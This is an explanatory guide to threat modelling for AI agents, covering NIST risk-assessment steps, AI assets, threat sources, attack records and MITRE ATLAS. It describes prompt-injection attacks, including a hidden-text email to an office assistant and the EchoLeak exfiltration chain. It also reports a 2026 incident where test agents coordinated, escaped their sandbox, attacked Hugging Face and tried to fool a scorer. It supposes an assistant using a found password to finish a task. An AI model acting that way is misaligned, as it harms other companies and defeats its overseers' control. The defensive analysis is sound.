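# Threat modelling for AI systems: gathering evidence on threats, past attacks, public opinion and weaknesses

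## What a threat model is and what assessors collect to build one

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and how. Security engineers have made threat models of ordinary computer systems for decades, and organisations that build or install AI systems now make them too. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* describes threat modelling as a way to identify, analyse and prioritise risks early, so that a team can prepare for failures and attacks.

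Assessors begin by collecting facts about what the system consists of, who might attack it, what attackers have already done to it or to similar systems, what the public reports and fears, and where the system is weak. They can work out some of this from the system's design, with aids such as STRIDE (a checklist of attack types) and attack trees (diagrams of the ways an attacker could reach a goal). They have to get the rest from records, tests and other people.

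### The basic terms, on one example

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. For example, an office assistant agent might run on a large language model, read an employee's email and the company's shared files, and send messages in the employee's name. An outsider who wants the company's salary list could send the employee an ordinary email about an invoice, with an added line in white text on a white background asking for the salary file to be sent to her address. The agent would read the hidden line while preparing a morning summary and might act on it.

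The outsider is a threat source, meaning a person, group, accident or system that could cause harm by exploiting or triggering a weakness. *Risk Management Guide for Information Technology Systems* (Stoneburner, Goguen and Feringa, 2002) defines a threat source more abstractly, as either an intent and a method for exploiting a weakness on purpose, or a situation and a method that may trigger one by accident. Its examples are concrete, though, and range from hackers and dishonest employees to floods and power failures.

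A vulnerability, or weakness, is a flaw in design, training, configuration or procedure that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The example has at least two. The model does not reliably separate the employee's instructions from text in an email, and whoever configured the agent allowed it to send files outside the company without asking anyone. The second would matter even without the first, because a careless request from an employee could also lead the agent to send a file to the wrong place.

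A threat is the potential for a particular threat source to exploit or trigger a particular weakness. Stoneburner and colleagues conclude that a threat source presents no risk if it has no weakness to exploit or trigger. For example, if the agent can write only to colleagues, the outsider still wants the salary list but can no longer have the agent mail it to her.

An attack is a deliberate attempt, so it has happened once the outsider sends the email, whether or not the agent acts on it. Definitions differ on whether the attempt must also be hostile. Stoneburner and colleagues count some well-meant acts as deliberate attacks, such as a programmer writing a Trojan horse (a program with a hidden function) to get round security and finish a job. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which replaced their guide, defines a cyber attack by its hostile purpose: to disrupt, disable,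 destroy or maliciously control a computing environment, to destroy the integrity of data, or to steal controlled information. An employee who rewords a request until the agent drops a restriction, in order to finish a report on time, has made an attack under the older definition but probably not under the newer one.

An incident is an event in which an AI system played a part in harm or a near miss, whether or not anyone attacked it. If the spam filter catches the outsider's email before the agent reads it, the attack has not caused an AI incident. An incident can also happen without an attack, as when the employee asks the agent to send the salary list to "Sam" in finance and the agent picks a Sam who works for a supplier. Attacks and incidents therefore overlap only in part, and an assessor who counts one as the other will get the wrong total.

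Risk comes last because it depends on the rest. Stoneburner and colleagues define it as a function of the likelihood that a given threat source will exercise a particular weakness and the impact on the organisation if that happens. Their guide scores each and multiplies the two scores. Microsoft objects to multiplying them for systems in very wide use, where a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day. It would instead rank risks by impact and use likelihood to choose the kind of response. An assistant in a single office works on a much smaller scale, though its underlying model may serve millions of people. Assessors need the same facts to apply either rule.

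### Three steps from the 2002 flowchart

Stoneburner and colleagues wrote their guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in July 2002 as Special Publication 800-30. The guide centres on a nine-step flowchart that shows the inputs and output of each step. The first three steps gather and sort facts. The later steps examine existing defences, rate likelihood, impact and risk, and finally produce recommendations and a written report.

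| Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System characterisation | Hardware, software, system interfaces, data and information, people, the system's mission | The system's boundary and functions; how critical and how sensitive the system and its data are |
| 2. Threat identification | History of attacks on the system; data from intelligence agencies, other government bodies and the mass media | A threat statement |
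| 3. Vulnerability identification | Reports of earlier risk assessments, audit comments, security requirements, security test results | A list of potential vulnerabilities |

Step 1 defines what the assessment covers. Assessors send out questionnaires, interview the people who run the system, read its documents and scan its network. Criticality means the system's importance to the organisation, and sensitivity means the level of protection its data require. The office assistant's boundary is hard to draw because the model may run on another company's computers, the mailbox receives text from strangers, and the shared folders hold files that nobody has opened for years. An assessor who includes only the agent's own software leaves out most of what the agent reads, including the text an outsider could use to attack it.

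In step 2, assessors turn information about possible causes of harm into a threat statement, a written list of the threat sources that apply to the system. The first input is the history of attacks. Stoneburner and colleagues draw this from records of break-ins, reports of security violations and incidents, and interviews with administrators, help-desk staff and users. The outside sources they name include the infrastructure protection centre that the FBI then ran and the federal government's computer incident response centre. They want the list tailored to the site. A data centre in a desert, for example, can leave out natural floods but not burst pipes, which could still flood its computer room. The assessors then estimate the motivation, resources and capabilities behind each human threat source.

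For the office assistant, the statement might name outsiders who want confidential files, an employee curious about colleagues' pay, a former employee whose account nobody closed, and a busy employee who gives the agent a vague instruction. The first input in the flowchart is the system's history of attacks, but this agent was installed last month and has none. The assessors have to use records of attacks on other organisations' systems, which may run on a different model and have different permissions.

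In Step 3 the assessors look for weaknesses in the system itself. They read earlier risk assessments and audit comments to learn what other people have already found. They also check the system against the security requirements in laws, standards and the organisation's own policies, and treat any unmet requirement as a potential weakness. This check can only find weaknesses that a written requirement covers. If the company has no rule about who approves the agent's outgoing messages, for example, the assessors will not find that gap this way.

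Test results make up the remaining input. The guide covers automated scanners that search a network for services with known weaknesses, planned tests of whether security measures work as specified, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would. Scanners produce false positives because a setting that looks like a flaw may be necessary for the site, which is a good reason for the output to be a list of *potential* vulnerabilities. Tests of a language model also produce false negatives. Microsoft points out that the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, so an agent that ignored the hidden line in one test may follow it in the next.

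The text of the guide also recommends sources that the flowchart omits, including public lists of known vulnerabilities and vendors' advisories about their own products. Which sources are useful depends on the system's stage of development. Before the system has been designed, assessors can examine only policies, planned procedures, requirements and the vendors' own security analyses. Once it is running, they can examine the system itself.

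After Step 1, the guide allows assessors to carry out the two searches, Steps 2 and 3, in parallel. Its examples then pair weaknesses with threats. In one, the weakness is that nobody removed the accounts of dismissed employees, the threat source is those employees, and the action is dialling into the company's network to reach its data. For the office assistant, the weakness is that the agent can email files to any address, and the threat source is an outsider who can email the agent.

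### What changed in 2012

NIST replaced its 2002 guide, SP 800-30, with a revised edition in September 2012. *Conducting Information Security-Related Risk Assessments* (Radack, 2012) outlines the new process, in which assessors prepare the assessment, conduct it, communicate the results and keep them up to date. They can assess a whole organisation, one of its business processes or a single information system. SP 800-39 took over as NIST's main guidance on risk management, leaving SP 800-30 to cover assessment.

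NIST now has assessors name their sources of information during preparation, before they identify any threats, and consider how timely, specific and relevant each outside source is. Its examples of outside sources are national and sector bodies that share threat information, research organisations and security companies. The mass media are not among them, although NIST mentions "open source" threat reports, which could include some journalism. Assessors can now use incident reports, security logs and help-desk tickets to identify both threats and weaknesses, whereas the older flowchart assigned each record to one step or the other.

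The revision also separates the threat source from the threat event, which is what the source might cause. Many sources can cause the same event: a server may go offline because of an attack, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. One event may exploit several weaknesses, and other events may exploit the same ones. NIST therefore warns that matching each threat with a single vulnerability can cause problems even for a single system. It suggests using threat scenarios, in which a series of events ends in harm. In the office assistant example, the outsider's email does nothing by itself. Harm occurs only if the agent reads the email, follows the hidden line, has access to the salary file and can send it out, and each stage depends on a different weakness.

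Alongside weaknesses, NIST lists predisposing conditions, which are facts about a system or its surroundings that make harm more or less likely once a threat event has begun. For example, an attack over a network is unlikely to harm a computer with no network connection. The appendices contain sample tables and scales, including one for rating how relevant a threat event is to the organisation.

NIST gives two cautions about risk assessments that apply fairly strongly to AI. Risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement", because they depend on the quality and trustworthiness of the data and on the skill of the people who interpret them. They also stay valid only for a limited time, because systems, threats and surroundings change. For example, the office assistant's provider can replace the underlying model without the office changing anything, and last spring's test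 results would then come from a different system.

Assessors today should follow the revised procedure, but the 2002 flowchart is still the more convenient inventory because it fits on one page and lists the inputs to each step.

### What there is to protect in an AI system

Step 1 of the flowchart covers hardware, software and data. The office assistant has all three, but it also has parts that fit those headings badly. According to Microsoft, ordinary software treats a stranger's input as data, while an AI system takes in conversation and instructions as a single stream, so a stranger's text can work as a command. The assistant has five things that need protection but that an inventory of an ordinary email program would omit or treat as harmless.

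Training data are the texts and examples the model learned from, including users' corrections if the provider trains on them. Data poisoning is tampering with this material so that the resulting model misbehaves. The *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published by the British and American cyber security agencies (NCSC and CISA) with partners in other countries, stress that training data define how the system behaves.

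Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that the model computes with, so anyone who copies them has the model. Loading weights from a third party could also let an attacker run programs on the machine, so NCSC and CISA advise treating such weights as untrusted code.

Prompts are the instructions the model receives, both the standing prompt the operator writes and the requests the employee types. Someone who can change the standing prompt can redirect the agent in every conversation.

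Retrieved documents are the emails and files that the agent pulls into the model's input while it works. They are open to prompt injection, which is text placed in a language model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The outsider's white-on-white line is an example, and she needed only the employee's email address to send it, not a password.

Tool permissions determine what the agent can do with what it has read. An agent that follows the hidden line produces an odd summary if it can only read and summarise, but it can leak the salary list if it can also send messages and attach files.

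The mailbox in this example is both an asset to protect and a route for attackers, and much the same is true of the training data and the weights. Microsoft therefore treats the process that assembles the prompt from instructions, stored memory and retrieved text as a security boundary. NCSC and CISA add two assets that are easy to forget, the system's logs and the developers' assessments of what the system can do and how it fails. The office assistant's logs may contain passages from every email it has read, which would make them as sensitive as the mailbox.

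Microsoft's own list of assets also includes users' safety and their trust in the system's output. Microsoft says teams often protect such assets too little because they are abstract. Including them brings in harms that a list of files and machines would exclude. For example, an employee who relies on a wrong summary and misinforms a client has been harmed, even though nobody attacked the system or stole anything.

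### Public opinion

Intelligence agencies and security logs seldom pick up harms of that sort. The mass media are the only public-facing input in the 2002 guide, and Stoneburner and colleagues point in particular to web-based sources such as SecurityFocus.com and SANS.org, which specialists ran for other specialists. The guide also has assessors question users and help-desk staff, but these people are inside the organisation. The procedure does not include the clients, suppliers and job applicants whose letters the office assistant reads.

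Public opinion is a broader input that includes press coverage, open online discussion, and the attitudes and experiences people report when asked. An assessor may learn from press coverage that a similar assistant leaked a company's files. Posts on forums and social networks may contain the wording people used to get such an assistant to ignore its restrictions. Staff who answer a survey may admit that they stopped checking the agent's drafts months ago, and clients may say they never knew software was reading their letters.

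News stories, online posts and surveys are separate inputs because they are unreliable in different ways. Editors choose stories that will interest readers. Anyone can post a claim online, and boasts are hard to tell from real findings. Survey answers record what people believe and remember, which may differ from what happened to them. An assessor who summarises all three as "the public is worried about AI" loses useful details.

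Assessors need to answer several separate questions about the office assistant. Who would want the salary list, and could that person get a message in front of the agent? Has anyone done this to a similar agent? Would this agent, with its present permissions, act on such a message? Has it already harmed somebody without any attack? The record of past attacks, a newspaper story, a survey of the staff and a test result can each help answer some of these questions but are of little use for the others.

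## Identifying threat sources: who or what could cause harm

The outsider who wants the salary list could be a bored teenager, a rival firm or a criminal group that sells payroll data. Any of them could send the same email, but they differ in how many times they would try, how well they would write each email and how much trouble they would risk. A threat statement that names only "outsiders" leaves out these differences, so assessors also describe each adversary (a threat source that acts on purpose).

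### Capability, intent and targeting

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, describes adversaries by their capability, intent and targeting in its Cyber Prep method, and NIST's 2012 guide uses the same three characteristics. Capability covers an adversary's resources, skill, knowledge and opportunity. Intent covers the outcomes it wants, the consequences it wants to avoid, and how much it cares about both. Targeting is how narrowly and persistently it goes after a particular organisation or activity.

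The 2002 guide already had assessors estimate motivation, resources and capabilities, so targeting is the main addition. A criminal who sends one hidden instruction to fifty thousand addresses will probably move on if the office assistant ignores it, but a rival who wants this company's salary data will try again next month with different wording and through other employees.

Opportunity is the part of capability that an AI system changes most. An outsider normally has to break into a network before she can give a computer instructions, but the office assistant reads mail from anyone. *AgentArmor* (2025), a paper on protecting agents from prompt injection, assumes an external attacker who reaches the agent only through emails or web pages that it processes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes an attacker who can type prompts into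 the model, see its answers and perhaps know which family of models it belongs to. An employee curious about colleagues' pay fits that second description. Unlike the outsider, who usually sees nothing unless the attack works, she can try twenty phrasings in an afternoon and learn from each reply, but she also risks losing her job.

A little evidence suggests that naming adversaries helps. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), practitioners at a small company rated three methods of threat modelling. The two methods that explicitly consider threat actors scored slightly higher, and the paper tentatively suggests this is because they helped practitioners reason about who might exploit a threat. Those two methods also had more detailed catalogues of threats, so the cause is hard to isolate.

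### Accidental and structural sources

NIST also recognises accidental sources (people who make mistakes in ordinary work), structural sources (failures of equipment or software) and environmental sources (such as natural disasters and power cuts). These sources have no intent or target, so assessors ask what could trigger them and how far the effects would spread. For example, an employee who gives a vague instruction may send one file to the wrong person, while an administrator who opens the whole shared drive to the assistant exposes every file on it until someone notices.

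With agents, the person who approves an action is also a possible accidental source of harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews and a survey of software practitioners on when they give AI assistants permission to act. Of those surveyed, 57.0% were more likely to agree if they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation, and 55.1% if safeguards limited risky actions. How closely they read a request depended partly on how often they had seen similar ones. One participant recalled an agent that asked to delete the C drive. Office staff may well check less carefully than software practitioners, so an assessor should keep the busy employee in the threat statement even if the assistant asks her before it sends anything.

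Structural failure can also be harder to notice in a language model than in other software. When a mail server breaks, mail stops arriving and people complain within the hour. If the provider changes the model and the assistant begins to misread attachments, its summaries will still be fluent, so the fault may last for weeks.

### AI as target, tool or source

News about "AI attacks" covers several kinds of event, including those where the AI system is the target. For example, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) cites a June 2026 report on security journalist Brian Krebs' website that hackers had used Meta's AI support bot to seize Instagram accounts. The white-on-white line in the invoice email would be another example.

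In other cases the attacker uses AI as a tool against victims who may not own any AI system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion operation that used the company's coding agent, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written.

The AI system can also be the source of harm, through actions that no adversary directed. These cases are easy to confuse with user accidents. If an employee tells the assistant to send a file to "Sam" and it picks the wrong Sam, the harm comes mostly from her vague instruction. But if she has told it to keep the file inside the company, and it uploads the file to a public site because the internal transfer failed, the assistant is the source of the harm.

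Only evidence about AI as a target or as a threat source is directly relevant to the office assistant's threat model. Criminals who use chatbots threaten every computer in the company, with or without the assistant. They affect the assistant's threat model under the capability heading, because an outsider with a good chatbot can write more convincing emails in more languages. An assessor who counts chatbot-written ransomware as an attack on AI will overstate how often people attack systems like this one.

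The categories can overlap in one event. If the outsider uses a chatbot to write the email that hijacks the assistant, the assessor should list her as the threat source, the chatbot as part of her capability and the assistant as the target.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of AI as a threat source comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI meant each agent to work without contact with the others or open access to the internet.

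METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents then began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents reached the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to do so. OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day in August, dates the compromise of parts of Hugging Face's live systems to 11–13 July. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

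The two reports differ on motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and Fortune (2026) had given much the same explanation in July. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the program that scored the tasks, rather than to steal answer keys. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of about 30–40% of its target programs. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the expected answers. But they had also wrongly inferred that the scorer would check how they got those answers, so they looked for a way to fool it.

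METR's account better explains why agents went on after they had the answers. If an agent is trying to pass a check rather than just find answers, an assessor should worry not only about where the answers are kept but about anything that reveals or affects the check, including logs, review rules and the reviewer's own files.

METR's numbers are more reliable than its finding on motive, because it counted the messages from a copy of the shared service's records but inferred the motive from the agents' written reasoning. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry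 covered and could remove confidential details. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some editorial decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

Sources disagree about how far the case applies to other systems. OpenAI calls it an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. It also reports, from its own measurements, that models can become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same tests when they run with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. But OpenAI traces the improvised messages back to May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its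 models were breaking out of test environments. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. It was not unusual for agents to get round restrictions to finish a task, although the scale of this attack was exceptional.

The incident justifies listing the AI system itself as a separate threat source in a threat statement. It does not fit NIST's types well. The agents pursued a plan for days, unlike someone making a slip, and looked for other ways to reach their goal, unlike a failed server. They also had no evident wish to harm Hugging Face. An assessor can still use the three headings for adversaries if she interprets them loosely. The agent's capability is what its permissions allow, plus whatever it can obtain by using them. Its intent is to complete the task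 and pursue whatever its training rewarded. Its target is anything that prevents it from finishing the task.

The entry should also name the conditions that make trouble likely, such as a task that the agent cannot finish by permitted means, or a shared place where agents can leave instructions for each other. Both can occur outside hacking tests. For example, if an employee asks the office assistant to file a contract on a client's website by Friday and the site rejects its login, the assistant might use a colleague's password that it finds in a shared folder. A statement limited to adversaries and human error would not cover this case, because the employee's request was clear and there was no attack.

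### Who supplies evidence on adversaries

Government agencies can obtain evidence that nobody else can, such as intercepted messages, seized servers and confidential reports from victims, but they publish little of it. Public assessments often rest on open sources instead, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) does. The British department commissioned Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, and Manchester Metropolitan University to review the literature up to February 2024. They also interviewed five of Grant Thornton's clients and two experts. Their 23 case studies mix real events with demonstrations of what an attack could do, and the reviewers acknowledge that real cases were scarce. The report covers weaknesses more than attackers, and it predates most office agents. The department has no product to sell, but because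 it makes security policy, it has some reason to find that present practice falls short.

AI laboratories can observe attackers who use their models. Anthropic, for example, can examine what users ask its Claude models and what the models answer. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, its investigators start from automated detection, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and open sources, and identify the people responsible where the evidence allows. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A laboratory cannot observe people who use a rival's model or run a model on their own machines, and it may never learn what happened to the victim.

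Its case studies are also a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic (2025) describes them as sophisticated cases that its team investigated in depth, so they probably leave out ordinary misuse. A broader dataset covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of them used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The share among all attackers could be quite different, because the dataset includes only those Anthropic caught.

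Anthropic concluded from the banned accounts that orchestration, roughly the ability to coordinate many steps of an operation, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer does. CyberScoop, a security news site, similarly wrote in its summary of the September report that AI has removed the skill advantage state-backed hackers had over lone criminals. An assessor who rates a lone outsider's capability as low because she works alone may therefore be wrong.

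Anthropic has an interest in this finding, since it makes Claude look powerful and the company look vigilant. Its commercial interest is even clearer where the same report discusses competitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that the report names Moonshot and DeepSeek among Chinese laboratories accused of copying Anthropic's models. The cases may all be accurate, but people outside the company cannot check most of them. Most also involve people using AI as a tool, so they can justify a higher capability rating for the outsider but do not show that anyone has attacked an office assistant.

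Security vendors see their customers' networks and whatever they scan in public. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reported that HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, found a malicious Hugging Face repository posing as OpenAI's. The laboratories might never have found it in their records of their own users. Vendors sell protection against the threats they find, so they have a reason to publicise threats and count them generously. In this case, Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer's report, which provides some confirmation from another company.

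Assessors who follow published reading lists may see little of this evidence. *Appendix D. Key Sources and Recommended Reading*, from the research institute RAND's guide to AI security, lists four works under threats, vulnerabilities and risk research, all of which analyse or classify what could go wrong. The wider list includes MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques with case studies, but none of the laboratories' misuse reports. A reader would therefore learn much more about possible attacks than about who carries them out.

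### How much access attackers have

Academic papers on AI security also describe adversaries, typically specifying what the attacker knows and can change. Practical assessments often use these assumptions. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) tested the assumptions against real systems. Between April and July 2023, they sent practitioners an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions, recruiting through social media, online communities and direct messages. They wanted people who worked directly with models or data, and did not send the questionnaire to anyone who said they only used tools like ChatGPT. Of the 271 people who took part, 201 answered every question.

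In the most common arrangement, reported in 32.8% of replies, third parties could submit inputs to the model and see its outputs. In another 25.1% they had no access, and in 7.4% they could submit inputs but not see the outputs. Grosse and colleagues then compared the answers with existing reviews of the research.

| What the attacker does | What research papers assumed | What practitioners reported |
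|---|---|---|
| Poisons the training data | 13 of 16 papers altered 10–30% of the data | Fewer than 10.7% took that share of their data from public sources |
| Alters an input to cause a wrong answer, with the model's weights in hand | Full access to the model and its inputs | 4.1% gave third parties both |
| Does the same without the weights | 8 of 11 papers needed 100–1,000 queries | 4.8% allowed a number in that range |
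| Copies the model by questioning it | 25 of 40 papers needed 100–100,000 queries | About 12% allowed a number in that range |

All six kinds of attack in the study were possible against some of the systems, but researchers tended to overestimate what attackers could do. The gap between research and practice in the number of queries is smaller than the table suggests, because roughly 16% of practitioners set no limit, and a system without one also permits an attack that needs five hundred queries. Grosse and colleagues make this point about attacks that copy a model, estimating that nearly 29% of systems allowed at least a hundred queries.

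The survey recorded only the access that practitioners knew about, and its sample leaned towards Europe and North America. It also came before agents were common in offices. Still, the outsider's access in the office example closely matches one of the survey's smaller groups, the 7.4% of systems that accepted inputs and returned nothing. She can submit text to the assistant but cannot normally see what it produces.

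Researchers in later papers still assume strong attackers, often deliberately. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that unrestricted access to the model is an unreasonable assumption for real systems, and that a company whose attackers had such access would have a larger security problem. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) gives the attacker the model's weights and full knowledge of the prompt. It concedes that this is often unrealistic but uses it to represent the strongest possible attack. In *SecInfer* (2025), the attacker knows the whole system, including its defences, but can alter only the data it reads. These assumptions are sensible for testing a defence, because one that withstands the strongest attacker should withstand weaker ones. In a threat statement, however, they will overstate what an ordinary criminal knows.

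Nobody seems to have repeated the survey for agents, but two newer studies measured related things. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports tests of two systems. Both let agents run any code with excessive privileges, open any file and connect to outside networks. Two systems are too few to estimate how common these weaknesses are, but they show why access to the model is now only part of the question, since an attacker who can influence such an agent can also use the agent's access.

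*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measured how often hostile text reaches an agent. Across 33,814 test runs with planted text, the agent read the text in 53.4%, with rates for individual models ranging from 40% to 63%. The tests recorded the corresponding failure in 20.4% of runs where the agent read the text and 0.2% of runs where it did not. Many attacks therefore failed because the agent never came across the text. An outsider has better odds with the office assistant, because it reads every new email for the morning summary.

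### A threat statement for the office assistant

The assessors can now write a short statement. For a source with no intent or target, they record what would trigger it and how far the harm would reach.

| Threat source | Capability | Intent or trigger | Target or reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who wants confidential files | Can email the assistant without a password; may use AI to write and vary messages; rarely sees the result | Money or a competitor's advantage; little fear of being caught | Any company with such an assistant, or this one in particular |
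| Employee curious about pay | Can question the assistant directly and learn from its replies | Curiosity, with fear of dismissal | The salary list |
| Former employee with an open account | Knows the files and still has a login | Grievance or a new employer's interest | This company only |
| Busy employee | Can give instructions and approve actions | A vague request, or approval without reading | Usually one message or file |
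| Administrator | Can change the assistant's permissions | A mistake in the settings | Every file the assistant can open |
| Provider's model or service | Every answer depends on it | A fault or an unannounced change | All users at once |
| The assistant itself | Its own permissions, plus any passwords it finds | A task it cannot finish by permitted means | Whatever stands in the way, possibly at another company |

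The statement omits attackers who would need the model's weights, because the office does not hold the weights and the provider has to consider that threat. It also omits foreign intelligence services, which a law firm with government clients should probably add and rate as highly persistent.

Some rows have stronger evidence than others. The company can check its own list of open accounts this afternoon, but the evidence for the outsider's capability comes from the reports of a company that sells AI and from tests in artificial settings. Her row should also be reviewed first, because a better chatbot could make it out of date within months.

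## Attack history: what counts as an attack and where the records are

The assessors have little evidence for the outsider's row in the threat statement. The obvious way to get more is to find out whether anyone has attacked a similar assistant before. Catalogues, databases and academic papers all list attacks on AI, but many of the entries are laboratory experiments, accidents, or frauds in which AI was only the criminal's tool, so the assessors need a rule for which entries to keep.

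### What belongs in the record

An attack history records attacks that have happened, rather than attacks that researchers have only shown to be possible. An event involving an AI system belongs in the history if someone deliberately tried to make the system misbehave or give something away while it was in real use and without its owner's consent. Failed attempts count too. An attack record is an account of one such event that gives at least the system, the approximate date and what the attacker did. Without those details, nobody can tell whether two accounts describe the same attack.

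This rule leaves out red-team exercises, in which an organisation has testers attack its own system, because the owner has agreed to them. It also leaves out a fraudster who uses a cloned voice to get money from a bank, because the bank's staff are the target and AI is the tool. The Hugging Face incident belongs in that company's attack history but not in the record for AI systems, because OpenAI's agents attacked its servers. If the report on Krebs' website is right, the takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's support bot meets every condition.

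Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is an older case that also belongs in the attack history. Within a day, users had it posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft withdrew it and said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness in the software. Many of those users probably just wanted a laugh, so it is debatable whether they were hostile enough to meet NIST's 2012 definition of an attack, but they deliberately took control of what a company's product posted in public.

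How they did it is less certain. Many of Tay's worst posts only repeated text that users had told it to repeat, which requires no learning. So although people often cite Tay as a case of data poisoning, because it learned from its conversations, it is weak evidence that poisoning happens in practice.

Altered road signs don't belong in a history of attacks. In a well-known 2018 experiment, American university researchers put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier labelled it a speed limit sign. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves and no car on the road used it, so the experiment wasn't an attack on anyone. The result is still good evidence that image classifiers have a weakness.

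EchoLeak is harder to classify, and it is the case most like the office assistant. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how one crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's mail and files, send data to an outsider without the user clicking on anything. The email evaded a classifier meant to catch hidden instructions and used an unusual link format that Microsoft's link filter missed. The software then sent the data out by automatically loading an image through a Microsoft Teams address that the security settings allowed.

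Security researchers at Aim Labs found the EchoLeak flaw and reported it to Microsoft, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Microsoft fixed it and said that no customers were affected. On that evidence, EchoLeak does not belong in a record of attacks. Its CVE number, CVE-2025-32711, identifies a flaw rather than an event. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit, which is fair in the sense that the product was real and widely used, but an assessor could easily take the phrase to mean that criminals used the exploit. If a customer later found a stranger's email in its logs that used the same trick, that email would be an attack and should be recorded.

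The last case is an accident. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had tried to fool the car, so her death is an AI incident but not evidence about attackers. An assessor of a self-driving car would still need the case, because the threat statement also has rows for faults and mistakes.

### How MITRE organises ATLAS

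ATLAS is MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK, an older catalogue for ordinary computer systems. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, calls these the "why" and the "how". Some techniques are divided into sub-techniques. Each case study describes one attack or test as a sequence of techniques.

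The outsider's attack on the office assistant would make a short case study. She finds the employee's address (reconnaissance) and hides an instruction in an email (prompt injection). The assistant then emails her the salary list, a technique MITRE has listed since September 2025 as "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation".

*Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) breaks down a longer example, an ATLAS case study in which Microsoft's own red team and one of its machine learning teams attacked the company's Azure cloud service. The teams read what Microsoft had published about its models, used valid accounts to enter the internal network, and found the training data and the model file. They used these to prepare inputs designed to mislead the model, then got access to the live service through an exposed interface and ran the inputs successfully. The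 case study shows in detail what an intruder could do, but by the rule above it isn't an attack record.

Other case studies come from security companies. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a firm that sells protection for AI agents, contributed one about Microsoft 365 Copilot. In it, an outsider intercepts an employee's request for a supplier's bank details and plants a false answer without breaking into anyone's account. Zenity calls this an attack pathway. An assessor who counted every ATLAS case study as an attack would be including pathways and exercises too.

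### How ATLAS grew

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 42 |

The 2021 figures come from MITRE's launch notes (2021), the September figures from MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and the November figures from Vectra AI. The most recent data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), is version 2026.07. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now publishes monthly. They also report that Secure AI, which MITRE started with member companies in 2024, helped to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The table probably already includes some of these, so they can't all be added to its totals.

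The table is not evidence that attacks increased. In September 2025 MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all about agents, but only one case study. The additions came from work by MITRE and Zenity to describe what attackers might do to agents, which were spreading quickly. MITRE also renames entries from time to time. In the same release, "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so anyone who compares two versions has to check whether a new name is a new technique.

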